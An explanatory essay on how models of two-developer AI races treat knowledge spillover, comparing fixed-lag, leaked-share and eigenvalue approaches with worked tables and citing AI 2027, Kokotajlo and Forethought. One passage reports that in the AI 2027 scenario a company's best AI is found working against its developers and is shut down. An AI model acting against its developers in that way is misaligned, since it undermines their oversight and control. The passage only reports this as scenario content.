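# How knowledge spillover is modelled in two-developer races to automate AI research

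## The two-developer model and the ways to measure a lead

Knowledge spillover is the progress a trailing AI developer makes because a leading developer got there first. The follower reads the leader's papers, hires its staff, studies its products or steals its files, and so learns in weeks what took the leader months to work out. Economists have studied the same process between firms and between countries for decades, mostly calling it diffusion, and writers on AI also call it leakage. Any model of a race between two AI developers needs a rule for spillover, and the choice of rule can determine whether the leader's advantage grows or shrinks.

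The question has become pressing because AI systems have started to do AI research. Developers improve their systems by using more compute (chips and time on them) or by improving the software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts nearly everything except the hardware as software, including the design of the neural network, the training algorithm, the methods for getting good data, and the tools and prompts used with a finished system. Until recently people did almost all of this work, but that is changing fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coders in-house grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. Full automation would mean AI that can do every task a remote researcher at a leading company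 does.

At that point, better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who then improve the software again. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, which works against this loop. Forethought gives a toy example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and progress is slowing down. If it takes only three papers, they need six weeks, and progress is speeding up.

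If a second developer is a few months behind, its AI researchers are a few months worse, so they do worse research, and a small lead might turn into a large one. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists this among the dangers of self-improving AI, because a wider gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that small differences in technical skill could lead to large differences in effective capability. Both papers mention this only in passing, and their equations follow a single line of progress. Checking these claims requires a model with a second developer and a clear definition of "ahead".

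### Three quantities that people call a lead

The software level, S, is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. It is measured in doublings. Software has doubled when the developer can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, or when the AI's ability has improved enough to speed up research as much as twice the copies would. S does not include how many chips a developer owns, so a developer with better software but far less compute may still have the weaker AI overall.

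Since progress comes in doublings, the algebra is easier with the natural logarithm, a = ln S. Each doubling adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to a. The pace is the monthly rate at which a rises. Software that doubles every six months has a pace of (ln 2)/6, or about 0.116.

With the subscripts L for the leader and F for the follower, the lead itself has three measures:

- The capability gap is G = a_L − a_F. A gap of 0.69 means that the leader's software is twice as good, and a gap of 2.3 that it is ten times as good.
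- The calendar lag, τ, is the time since the leader stood where the follower stands now. In symbols, a_L(t − τ) = a_F(t).
- The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today.

"Six months ahead" could refer to either of the last two, which can differ by a lot. The economist Gan (2026) distinguishes all three in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper on agreements to pause AI development, but uses a different scale. Gan's capability index runs from 0, for AI that automates machine learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A gap in that paper is therefore a distance on the index, and no simple formula converts it to a ratio of software levels.

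Gap and lag are easy to convert. The gap is everything the leader has learned during the lag, so

G = τ × (the leader's average pace over the last τ months).

When the pace is steady, the lead in natural-log units is the lag multiplied by the pace. If software doubles every six months, the pace is 0.116 per month, so a six-month lag gives a lead of 6 × 0.116 = 0.69, or a factor of 2. The same lag gives a larger lead when the pace is faster, and nobody knows the present pace well. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect mostly run from threefold to tenfold a year, which would make a six-month lag a factor of 1.7 to 3.2.

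Calculating catch-up time requires a further assumption about how the follower progresses once the leader has stopped. A follower with the same fixed resources as the leader and no outside help takes as long to cover the remaining distance as the leader did, so its catch-up time equals its lag. If it covers that distance at half the leader's speed, it needs twice the lag. A follower that has relied partly on the leader's discoveries also needs longer than its lag, because it has less left to copy as it approaches the halted leader. Gan uses a lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve months. Both targets come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgments rather than measurements.

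### What a developer achieves by its own research

The usual growth law for software comes from the economics of innovation. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) writes it as

dS/dt ∝ (research input)^λ × S^(1−β).

Here β captures how much harder improvements get to find as software gets better, and λ, which is at most 1, captures the waste when many researchers work side by side and get in each other's way. The research input combines thinking with computing power for experiments, and α is the weight of the thinking. Once AI does all the research, the amount of thinking is proportional to S, because better software means more or better AI researchers on the same chips. Hold compute fixed, divide by S, and the law collapses to

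da/dt = b·e^(ka), with k = λα − β.

This is the own-research law. The constant b combines the developer's compute and everything else that stays fixed. Each doubling of software multiplies the pace of progress by 2^k, so progress accelerates if k is above zero, stays steady if k is zero, and slows if k is below zero.

Forethought mostly works with a different parameter, the returns to research r = λα/β, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Since k = β(r − 1), k has the same sign as r − 1. (In the 2026 paper r stands for 1 + λ − β, a different number with the same threshold at 1.)

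Whether the world is above the threshold remains a matter of judgment. Forethought puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation. To get the median, it started from a figure of 1.4 for image recognition and made five adjustments, one of which doubles the number and another of which nearly halves it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the world is below the threshold at present, when people still do part of the work. They roughly calculate that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score for AI systems, would have to raise research productivity by 15% for progress to accelerate unaided. The recent figure is about 9%, and that relies on a fourfold speed-up reported by Anthropic's own engineers, which they think is very likely too high. They also think the feedback is getting stronger.

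The size of k matters as well as its sign. Forethought's median values (λ = 0.6, α = 0.5, β = 0.25) give k = 0.05, so progress accelerates slowly. Each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before, and software has to double twenty times before the doublings come twice as fast.

A positive k also implies that the pace becomes infinite at a finite date, 1/(k × the current pace) months away, which nobody expects of real software. Forethought pointed out in 2026 that this result depends partly on the choice of a power law, since other formulas give faster-than-exponential growth with no such date. It also noted that the pace cannot become infinite unless the time for one trip round the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. The law therefore describes only some stretch of progress, possibly a long one, and anything derived from it has the same limit.

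### Two developers who share nothing

If two developers have the same b and the same k, and no knowledge passes between them, the calendar lag between them stays constant for any k. In the own-research law, a developer's pace depends only on its current software level, so the follower moves at each level exactly as fast as the leader did at that level. A follower that is τ months behind therefore retraces the leader's path τ months late.

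The capability gap behaves differently. Its rate of change is the difference between the two paces,

dG/dt = b·e^(k·a_L) − b·e^(k·a_F).

With a_L above a_F, this is positive when k is positive, zero when k is zero and negative when k is negative. A closed formula takes two more steps. Write v for the pace. Under the own-research law 1/v falls by k every month, so two developers τ months apart on the same path satisfy 1/v_F − 1/v_L = kτ. The ratio of their paces is also e^(kG), and putting the two facts together gives

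G = (1/k)·ln(1 + kτ·v_L).

For k close to zero this goes back to lag times pace.

Some numbers make the difference vivid. Forethought considers a first doubling that takes one month, with no crowding among researchers and no bottleneck from experiments, so that k = 1 − 1/r. Put a follower one month behind such a leader and leave it there:

| r | k | Day on which the leader completes its fifth doubling | Leader's software relative to the follower's, after the first doubling | The same, after the fifth doubling |
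|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 296 | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 | 0 | 150 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 0.67 | 73 | 2 times | 10 times |

In every row the follower is one month behind from beginning to end. Someone who tracked only the lag would see three identical races.

While the gap G is small, it grows at a rate of roughly k × pace × G. The product k × pace, written κ, is the self-improvement feedback, which is how much faster the gap grows for each unit of gap. With k = 0.05 and software doubling every six months, κ is about 0.006 per month, so the gap widens by a little over half a percent a month, which hardly anyone would notice. The feedback becomes strong only if the pace is much higher, as forecasters expect it to be with automation.

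Forethought assumes that software has been doubling every three months and estimates that full automation would speed this up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. At the median, a doubling takes about eleven days, and κ rises to roughly 0.09 per month with the same k. The jump in pace affects the gap far more than κ does. Before automation, a six-month lag is worth two doublings, a factor of 4. If the leader automates its research six months before the follower, and k is zero so that there is no acceleration beyond the jump, the leader goes through sixteen doublings before the follower automates. Its software is then about 65,000 times as good as the follower's, although the lag is still six months.

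The calculation isn't a reliable forecast, because it assumes that automation arrives in one step and, implausibly, that the follower learns nothing from a rival tens of thousands of times more efficient. It does explain why people who expect automated research worry about a lead of a few months, which would be harmless at the ordinary pace.

The gap may eventually close, even without spillover. Software presumably has an upper limit on given hardware, and Forethought models this by lowering r slightly with each doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, and k is negative from then on. Once two identical developers have both passed that point, the gap between them starts to close, and both end up at the same ceiling. The leader's advantage is then temporary, and the outcome depends on what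 the leader can do with it while it lasts.

### Less compute, and growing compute

Real followers are seldom identical to the leader. The general rule for the lag is

dτ/dt = 1 − (follower's pace now) / (leader's pace when it stood at the same level).

A follower with less compute has a smaller b, so the fraction is below 1 and the follower loses time every month. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace. With compute fixed, a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute then progresses at half the leader's speed, and its lag grows by half a month every month. A six-month lag becomes twelve months after a year, again whatever k is. The gap in software quality can level off even as the lag keeps growing. With k at −0.43, the lag of a follower at half speed grows without limit, but the leader's software levels off at about five times as good as the follower's.

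The follower has a larger handicap in Gan's own scenario, where its research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date. Without any outside knowledge, such a follower would initially fall behind by about 0.8 months every month. If followers this weak still stay within half a year of the frontier, spillover must be the main reason.

Growing compute, by contrast, shortens the follower's lag. If the two developers have equal compute that grows over time, the follower reaches each software level later than the leader did but with more chips, so it gets through that level faster. In Gan's calibration, compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. At that rate, a six-month lag shrinks to 2.7 months within a year, even if no knowledge passes between the developers.

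The capability gap does not shrink with the lag. If k is zero, both developers have the same pace at any given date, so the gap stays constant and the lag falls only because the leader now covers that distance in less time. If k is positive, the gap widens while the lag falls. A leader whose advantage has dropped from six months to three can therefore still be pulling away in capability. Catch-up time shrinks too. In Gan's model, the follower needs 12 months to reach a frozen frontier if it starts at the beginning of an agreed pause, 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts after two years, although the capability gap is the same at all three dates.

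### Adding the spillover

The complete model has one equation for each developer:

da_L/dt = b_L·e^(k·a_L)

da_F/dt = b_F·e^(k·a_F) + spillover

In the two-developer model, the leader advances only through its own research. Leaders also learn from followers, but leaving this out keeps the focus on the disputed term, spillover from the leader to the follower. That term can greatly affect the outcome. In simulations of competition over AI, RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* finds one regime in which forces such as technology diffusion damp an early lead and another in which feedback compounds a modest lead into extreme dominance. Spillover can be modelled as keeping the follower a fixed number of months behind or as giving it an immediate share of each new discovery. It can also close a set fraction of the gap each month, which leads to a steady lag if progress is steady, and this catching-up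 can be limited to what the follower is able to absorb. Spillover can also happen all at once, when someone steals or publishes the leader's system.

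## A follower that trails by a fixed number of months

The simplest spillover rule puts the follower where the leader stood a set number of months ago:

a_F(t) = a_L(t − τ), with τ constant.

The calendar lag τ can vary in general, but here it is constant. The follower can use each of the leader's discoveries after the same delay, whether the discovery took a year of human work or an afternoon of automated research.

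The follower's pace is then the leader's pace τ months ago, and spillover makes up whatever the follower's own research doesn't supply:

spillover = (leader's pace τ months ago) − b_F·e^(k·a_F).

With constant compute and a fixed lag, a follower with half the leader's b gets half its progress from spillover. If the two have the same b, spillover is zero, because two identical developers keep a constant lag even if they share nothing. A constant lag therefore doesn't prove that there is spillover.

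A follower with less compute than the leader can keep a steady lag without spillover, as long as compute is growing. Suppose the leader's compute doubles every six months and the follower always has half as much. The follower then has exactly the compute that the leader had six months ago, so it can retrace the leader's path six months late without learning anything from the leader. If it starts with a shorter or longer lag, the lag drifts towards six months. Inferring spillover from a steady lag therefore requires knowing how much compute the follower has and how fast compute has been growing.

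### The gap when research speeds up

Under this rule the capability gap changes at the rate

dG/dt = (leader's pace now) − (leader's pace τ months ago).

If the follower trails by six months and software doubles every six months, the leader is one doubling ahead, a factor of 2. If automation then cuts the doubling time to one and a half months, the leader is 2.5 doublings ahead (a factor of 5.7) after three months and four doublings ahead (a factor of 16) after six. The gap stays there until the pace changes again. In natural log units, it has risen from 0.69 to 2.77, while the lag has remained six months.

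If the follower trails by a fixed number of months, the capability gap grows whenever progress accelerates. A forecaster who assumes both a fixed lag and accelerating research has therefore assumed a growing gap, and can't present it as a finding.

### Leads quoted in months

The AI Futures Project uses something close to this rule. In AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, the fictional American company OpenBrain races a fictional Chinese company, DeepCent. *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's defence of the scenario, summarises the race as China lagging by three to six months through 2028. The research group Epoch AI has measured a slightly longer average lag for Chinese models, of seven months.

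The argument depends mainly on compute. The group estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, and expects those shares to hold through 2027. But many companies split the American chips, while the group expects China to pool most of its own. The leading American project would then have 15–20% of the world's compute, compared with 10% for the Chinese project.

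The group doubts that Chinese talent could make up the difference, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model, a research workforce a thousand times larger, with every member as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25-fold, so a twofold to fourfold advantage in talent would have little effect.

Spillover keeps the lag short. The group thinks that companies constantly pick up each other's research secrets, and that this is why all the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other. Governments could crack down on the leaks, but measures such as isolating researchers on a military base would make many of them quit, which would slow the leader too.

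All this supports a lag that is short but not zero. The figure of three to six months is a judgment, and the group shows no calculation deriving it from chip shares and leaks. The evidence for the scenario's starting value is also thin. In a footnote, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their three co-authors compare DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, with OpenAI's o1, which came out a month earlier. They think the true gap was longer than a month, because OpenAI probably had something about as good as R1 a few months before it launched o1.

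Compute growth allows a rough check. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's calibration, a project with 10% of the world's compute has as much as a leader with 15–20% had 3.5 to 6 months earlier. That nearly reproduces the group's range with no spillover at all. In AI 2027, however, compute takes about a year to double, which would make the lag 7 to 12 months, and leaks and theft would have to shorten it to the group's range.

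The lag varies in the AI 2027 scenario itself. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. After stealing one of OpenBrain's models, it is two months behind from August to October 2027. In the ending where the race continues, it is three months behind in November 2027.

The capability gap at least doubles between early 2026 and August 2027, even though the lag shrinks from six months to two. The scenario gives each company a multiplier for how many times faster its algorithms improve than they would if people worked without AI. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, so a six-month lag equals roughly nine months of unaided human research. The multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027 and 25 in August, so a two-month lag in August equals between 20 and 50 months.

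DeepCent's multiplier in August is 10, the same as OpenBrain's two months earlier, which is what a fixed lag would produce. But the authors add that the gap is "more likely to lengthen than shorten" because of new restrictions on chip exports, and a fixed lag cannot represent a changing gap.

The forecast also depends on when the intelligence explosion happens. The group agrees that if it comes only in the 2030s, China will be in a strong position, because by then it may be making large numbers of its own chips. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) later put the full automation of coding three to five years further off than the model behind the scenario had, a delay that favours China by the group's reasoning.

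Other writers assume, with less argument, that a lead stays the same number of months as AI research is automated. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander considers an America on track to reach superintelligence three months before China. He thinks China might then consider something as drastic as strikes on American data centres. A three-month lead could matter that much only if a great deal happened in those months.

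Anthropic's *2028* (2026) treats the lead as something policy can change. Anthropic has a stake in the matter because it sells frontier models. The paper puts American models at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and describes two futures. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese developers from training on outputs harvested from American models. The American lead in 2028 is then 12 to 24 months and growing, and China matches that year's American breakthroughs only in 2029 or 2030. In the other, the lead is a few months.

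Anthropic does not say how much better the leading AI would be. If software doubles every six months, a 12-month lead is a factor of 4 in software. If the doubling time has fallen to one and a half months, a three-month lead is also a factor of 4, so the software gap in the future that Anthropic calls "neck-and-neck" could be just as large.

### Where a fixed lag fails

If the leader stops, the follower under this rule repeats the leader's last τ months of progress, catches up after exactly τ months, and then stops too because it has nothing left to copy. Gan's combination of a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time is therefore impossible under this rule.

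How spillover is modelled affects how long a leading company can pause. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes a plan in which the leading company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment, the problem of AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. With a fixed lag, a company that is six months ahead can stop for six months before a rival catches up. In Gan's calibration, the same company could stop for twelve months.

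AI 2027 has a similar case in its other ending. In October 2027, OpenBrain is two months ahead of DeepCent when it discovers that its best AI, which speeds up research 70-fold, is working against it. OpenBrain shuts that AI down and builds a more transparent one that speeds up research only 20-fold. By December the two companies are level. A follower with a fixed two-month lag would also take two months to catch up if the leader stopped, but OpenBrain went backwards, so DeepCent had less ground to cover.

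Later events in AI 2027 don't fit a fixed lag, which would have put DeepCent back exactly two months behind. Instead, once the companies are level, the one with more compute takes the lead. The US government has meanwhile transferred most of the compute of OpenBrain's domestic rivals to OpenBrain, which now has five times as much as DeepCent. By February 2028, AI 2027 gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 200 and DeepCent one of 150.

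A follower with a fixed lag can never overtake the leader, since it only reaches levels the leader has already reached. But Parker Whitfill suggests in an Effective Altruism Forum post that a fast follower could use the leader's latest model to build the next one, which would put it ahead despite having spent far less on research. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes, for planning, that trailing companies will pass the leader within 1 to 12 months.

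The most serious defect of a fixed lag is that the follower's own effort has no effect on its progress. If the follower doubles its compute, spillover falls by exactly as much as its own research rises, so its software level is no higher than it would have been. If it dismisses all its researchers, it still trails by the same number of months. If it has more compute than the leader, spillover has to be negative, which would mean that outside knowledge made it worse at research.

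If the follower always trailed by the same number of months, export controls on its chips would also be pointless. The AI Futures Project and Anthropic both believe that such controls matter. The AI Futures Project thinks enforcement could determine whether the American lead shrinks to almost nothing by 2030 or stays strong to 2035 and beyond. Both organisations therefore treat a lead in months as a summary of a forecast under particular assumptions about compute, not as a mechanism, so a modeller who changes those assumptions has to change the lag as well.

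### A delay that shrinks as research speeds up

Reproducing a rival's discovery is itself research, so AI that speeds up discovery should also speed up copying. A simple way to allow for this is to split the delay in two:

τ = c + w/m.

Once the pace has settled, the leader is ahead by (w + c·m)/D doublings. Here m is how many times faster research runs than before automation, w is the part of the original delay spent on research work, c is the part that takes the same calendar time regardless, and D is the doubling time before automation.

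With an original delay of six months and a doubling time of six months, the leader's software compares with the follower's as follows:

| Speed of research | Doubling time | Whole delay fixed (c = 6, w = 0) | One month fixed (c = 1, w = 5) | Whole delay shrinks (c = 0, w = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 4 | 1.5 months | 16 times | 2.8 times | 2 times |
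| 25 | about a week | 34 million times | 32 times | 2 times |

If the whole delay shrinks in proportion as research speeds up, the gap never grows, however fast progress becomes. The gap widens again if even one month of the delay stays fixed, though on a far smaller scale. The factor of 34 million is a good reason to distrust a constant lag when research is very fast.

How much a real delay would shrink depends on what takes up the time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* mentions researchers gossiping, staff moving to developers with less compute, and breakthroughs being reconstructed from public information. Just learning that something works can also prompt rivals to work hard on reproducing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. The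 team presumably spent much of that time on coding and experiments, which automated researchers could do faster.

However, the follower would be copying with its own automated researchers, which would be worse than the leader's. With the multipliers that AI 2027 gives for August 2027, five months of copying work would take half a month at DeepCent's speed and six days at OpenBrain's.

Other parts of the delay depend on how quickly people and institutions act. Recruiting someone from a rival takes about as long as it ever did. Developers often release a model a few months after getting the internal results, partly because they test it for dangers first. They can also stop releasing their best models, as OpenBrain does, and tighten security against spies, so the delay may grow while research accelerates.

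The follower's delay probably has a physical minimum too. Forethought expects that developers will at some point be unable to shorten each cycle of the self-improvement loop any further, and a follower needs at least part of a cycle to turn a borrowed idea into a better AI. Once the delay reaches this minimum, any further rise in the leader's pace widens the gap, just as it does with a fixed lag.

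## Leakage of a share of each new discovery

Under a fixed lag, the follower eventually gets everything the leader discovers. A leader may instead keep some discoveries to itself for good, while others get out almost at once through a paper, a product demonstration or a chat between friends at rival companies. The leaked share, θ, is the fraction that gets out, between 0 and 1:

follower's pace = own research + θ × leader's pace,

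or, in symbols,

da_F/dt = b_F·e^(k·a_F) + θ·(da_L/dt).

If θ is 0.3 and the leader's software improves by 10% in a month, the follower's software improves by about 3%, in addition to any progress the follower makes itself.

Economists have long modelled competing firms this way. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988), each of two firms cuts its production costs by the amount of its own research plus a fixed fraction of its rival's. RAND's simulations of competition over AI also use a persistent fraction.

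Subtracting the follower's pace from the leader's gives the change in the capability gap:

dG/dt = (1 − θ) × leader's pace − follower's own research.

The leak slows the growth of the gap by θ times the leader's pace, however far behind the follower is. Suppose the leader's software doubles every six months, k is zero, and the follower's own research runs at half the leader's pace. With no leak, the leader gains one doubling a year on the follower. If θ is 0.3, the leader takes 30 months to gain a doubling, and if θ is 0.5, the gap stays constant.

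Leakage alone can't close an existing gap, because discoveries leak only when they are new. A follower that does no research of its own falls further behind if the leaked share θ is below 1, and stays exactly as far behind as it started if θ = 1.

The gap shrinks only if the follower's own research runs at more than 1 − θ of the leader's pace. In Gan's scenario, where a follower's research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, at least 87% of the leader's discoveries would have to leak to stop the gap from growing. If k is positive, the size of the gap matters too, because the follower's own research is slower the further behind it is. With equal compute, a k of 0.05 and a tenth of discoveries leaking, the gap shrinks if the leader's software is less than about 8 times as good as the follower's, and grows if it is better than that.

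### When the leader stops, and when the follower is strong

If the leader stops, the spillover stops immediately. Suppose a follower is one doubling behind and keeps pace by doing half the work itself and getting the other half from leaks. Its lag is six months. Once the leader stops, the follower moves at half speed and needs twelve months to catch up. Gan uses these two figures, which a fixed lag can't reproduce.

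Under the leaked-share rule, the follower slows down when the leader halts because there are no new discoveries to leak, but this reasoning is dubious. A real follower could still study the leader's papers and products, and the leader's staff would still change jobs, so the follower would keep learning from earlier discoveries it had missed. The rule therefore probably overstates how long a leader can pause without losing its lead.

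The rule also goes wrong when the follower is good at research. If both developers have the same compute and k is zero, the follower's pace is 1 + θ times the leader's. The follower overtakes the leader but still receives a share of the former leader's discoveries, including many it must already have made. A modeller can avoid this by counting only discoveries that are new to the follower, or by letting both developers draw on the same shared knowledge.

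### Kokotajlo's three-year lead

An argument about AI takeover depended on shared knowledge of this kind. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) responds to people who expect AI to transform the world gradually, "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", a phrase credited to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Many of them conclude that no single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly a large enough lead to take over the world. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that one could.

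The argument starts from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo claims that several times in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology, so a project would only have to keep one for a few years.

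A common objection was that the project would have to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied with a toy model in which each project either publishes or hoards each discovery, and can use its own hoard plus everything published. The project with the largest hoard then has the most to work with, even if the others together discover far more. It also adds to its hoard slightly faster than the second-best project, so its lead grows.

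Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). The mistake was to treat a lead in hoarded ideas as a lead in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a three-year lead requires ten times as many hoarded ideas as before.

The review compares the race to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one after the other. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered the ramp three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at the top. If the leading project produces only 10% of its new ideas in-house and takes the other 90% from public discoveries, it is like a leading car that gets most of its acceleration from a strong wind blowing equally on both cars. Its lead grows slightly in distance but shrinks dramatically in time.

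The analogy is easy to turn into equations. Let n be the number of ideas a project can use, h the rate at which it turns existing ideas into new ones, and W the flow of public ideas:

dn_L/dt = h·n_L + W

dn_F/dt = h·n_F + W

Subtracting the follower's rate of new ideas from the leader's cancels W, so the lead in ideas grows at the rate h however strong the wind is. The lead in time is roughly the lead in ideas divided by the leader's pace. With no wind, the pace also grows at the rate h, so the lead in time stays constant. If the wind supplies 90% of the leader's new ideas throughout, the pace grows at the rate 10h. When the pace has risen tenfold, the lead in ideas has risen by a factor of only 1.26, the tenth root of ten.

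For a project that starts 100 ideas and three years ahead, the figures are:

| Pace of progress | Lead in ideas, no wind | Lead in time, no wind | Lead in ideas, 90% wind | Lead in time, 90% wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3 years | 100 | 3 years |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3 years | 126 | 4.5 months |
| 100 | 10,000 | 3 years | 158 | 17 days |

The follower's pace here is its in-house research plus 0.9 times the leader's pace. This is the leaked-share rule with θ = 0.9, although the shared ideas come from a public pool and the leader leaks nothing. The follower doesn't overtake because the public pool speeds up both projects.

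The change in the capability gap depends on how much each idea improves software. If every idea improves it by the same percentage, the gap grows with the lead in ideas, by 26% in the second row. If every idea adds the same fixed amount, a lead of 126 ideas matters much less once both projects have ten times as many ideas, and the gap shrinks about as fast as the lead in time.

A commenter on the review asked whether the ability to take over the world would depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and called the model "a bit janky". The model tied power to the lead in time and separately assumed that the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo thought there was probably a better model based on ideas, and wanted data on whether the years needed for a decisive advantage had really fallen in step with the rise in ideas per year.

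The commenter seems right about the measure, but changing it doesn't rescue the 2019 argument. If the necessary lead in time shrinks exactly as fast as progress speeds up, the necessary lead in ideas stays at 30 years' worth of progress at the old pace. A project that starts three years ahead has three years' worth. If nothing leaks, a tenfold speed-up turns that into 30 years' worth, which is why the original argument looked sound. If 90% of each new discovery leaks, the lead grows to only 3.8 years' worth after a tenfold speed-up and 4.8 after a hundredfold one, still far short of the 30 it needs.

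The leader would have to make half of its new ideas in-house for a hundredfold speed-up to turn three years' worth into thirty. The review suggests that it would probably be enough for one corporation to do 30% of the relevant research at the start. In these equations, a constant 30% yields only 12 years' worth, so 30% would be enough only if the initial lead were larger or the in-house share rose along the way. The share could well rise if the leading companies stop publishing, as Kokotajlo expected them to.

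### Whether the leaked share survives faster research

A constant θ implies that a leader whose research speeds up a hundredfold also leaks a hundred times as many discoveries a month. Kokotajlo rejected this in 2019, arguing that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which will not become 10 to 100 times faster, so the number of leaks should rise only a little. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

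If the number of leaked discoveries per month stays the same, θ falls as the leader's pace rises. Whether θ or the number of leaks stays constant can greatly affect the leader's advantage. In the earlier case, the leader is six months ahead and its software doubles every three months until automation makes progress eight times faster. Suppose that, before automation, the follower gets half its progress from its own research and half from a leaked share of 0.5. If θ stays at 0.5, the follower reaches automation in about 40 days, when the leader's software is 12 times as good as the follower's. If the number of leaks stays the same, θ falls from 0.5 to 1/16 and the follower needs the full six months, by which time the leader's software is again 65,000 times as good.

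Kokotajlo returned to this point in 2025, in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a post by Tom Davidson of Forethought. He argued that if China were progressing at 100 times the normal speed, American engineers would still take about as long as ever to take apart and reproduce a Chinese product. He added that leaks might even stop, because no human would know the important secrets any more and nobody could plant a human spy in a data centre where the researchers are AIs.

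Davidson replied that copying should speed up as much as designing, since it is the same work with added clues, such as a finished product or a public demonstration. Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but thought they account for only a small part of diffusion, and that OpenAI had probably revealed more by selling o1 and publishing about it.

Kokotajlo and Davidson had been imagining different followers. Kokotajlo had people in mind, and accepted that diffusion might also speed up almost a hundredfold if both sides had similarly capable AI. But a follower six months behind in an intelligence explosion as fast as AI 2027's would not have similarly capable AI. Kokotajlo estimated by eye that its research would still be about 100 times slower than the leader's. Davidson estimated that a six-month lead would give the leader perhaps a thousand times more researchers, who would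 think four times faster and be much smarter. He agreed that a country relying on the follower's AI could plausibly be too slow to catch up by reverse engineering.

They mostly discuss countries that copy physical technology, whereas copying an algorithm requires no new factory. Still, both make the leaked share depend on how good the follower's AI is compared with the leader's. A model that holds θ constant through automation therefore probably overstates how much leaks to a follower that is far behind.

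### Leakage in both directions

Leaders learn from followers too. If each developer receives a share θ of the other's own research, the gap changes at the rate

dG/dt = (1 − θ) × (leader's own research − follower's own research).

When discoveries leak both ways, the gap between the developers changes more slowly, but in the same direction. If a third of each developer's discoveries leak to the other, a gap that would have grown still grows, but at two thirds of the rate it would without leakage at the same software levels. A follower can no longer overtake an equally well-equipped leader just by receiving leaks.

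But exchange can also make both developers faster, and the formula leaves out what they do with the extra knowledge. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this for any number of developers. Burtsev takes a small improvement beyond what a developer was on course for and divides the resulting gain in research productivity by the rise in difficulty to get a reproduction number. If this number is above 1, the extra improvement leads to larger and larger ones, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. For a single developer, the number amounts to Forethought's r, with the same threshold.

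For several developers, Burtsev uses a matrix. Its diagonal entries are each developer's gain from its own improvements, and the other entries are its gains from other developers' improvements. Each entry is divided by how fast the recipient's own research gets harder. The reproduction number of the whole matrix is its largest eigenvalue, where an eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales a set of improvements without changing their proportions. If the largest eigenvalue exceeds 1, the developers are self-amplifying together, even if each would be below 1 alone.

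Take two identical developers, each with an own gain of 0.7 and a transfer of 0.5 from the other. Counting in development cycles, with L and F for their extra improvements,

next L = 0.7·L + 0.5·F

next F = 0.5·L + 0.7·F

If both developers have the same extra improvement, each cycle multiplies it by 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, so it grows. If one developer is ahead of its expected path by as much as the other is behind, each cycle multiplies the difference between them by 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so it almost vanishes. If transfer runs only from leader to follower, both eigenvalues are 0.7 and nothing amplifies. The table shows what happens to one extra unit of improvement that starts with the leader.

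| Cycle | Leader, two-way transfer | Follower, two-way transfer | Leader, one-way transfer | Follower, one-way transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
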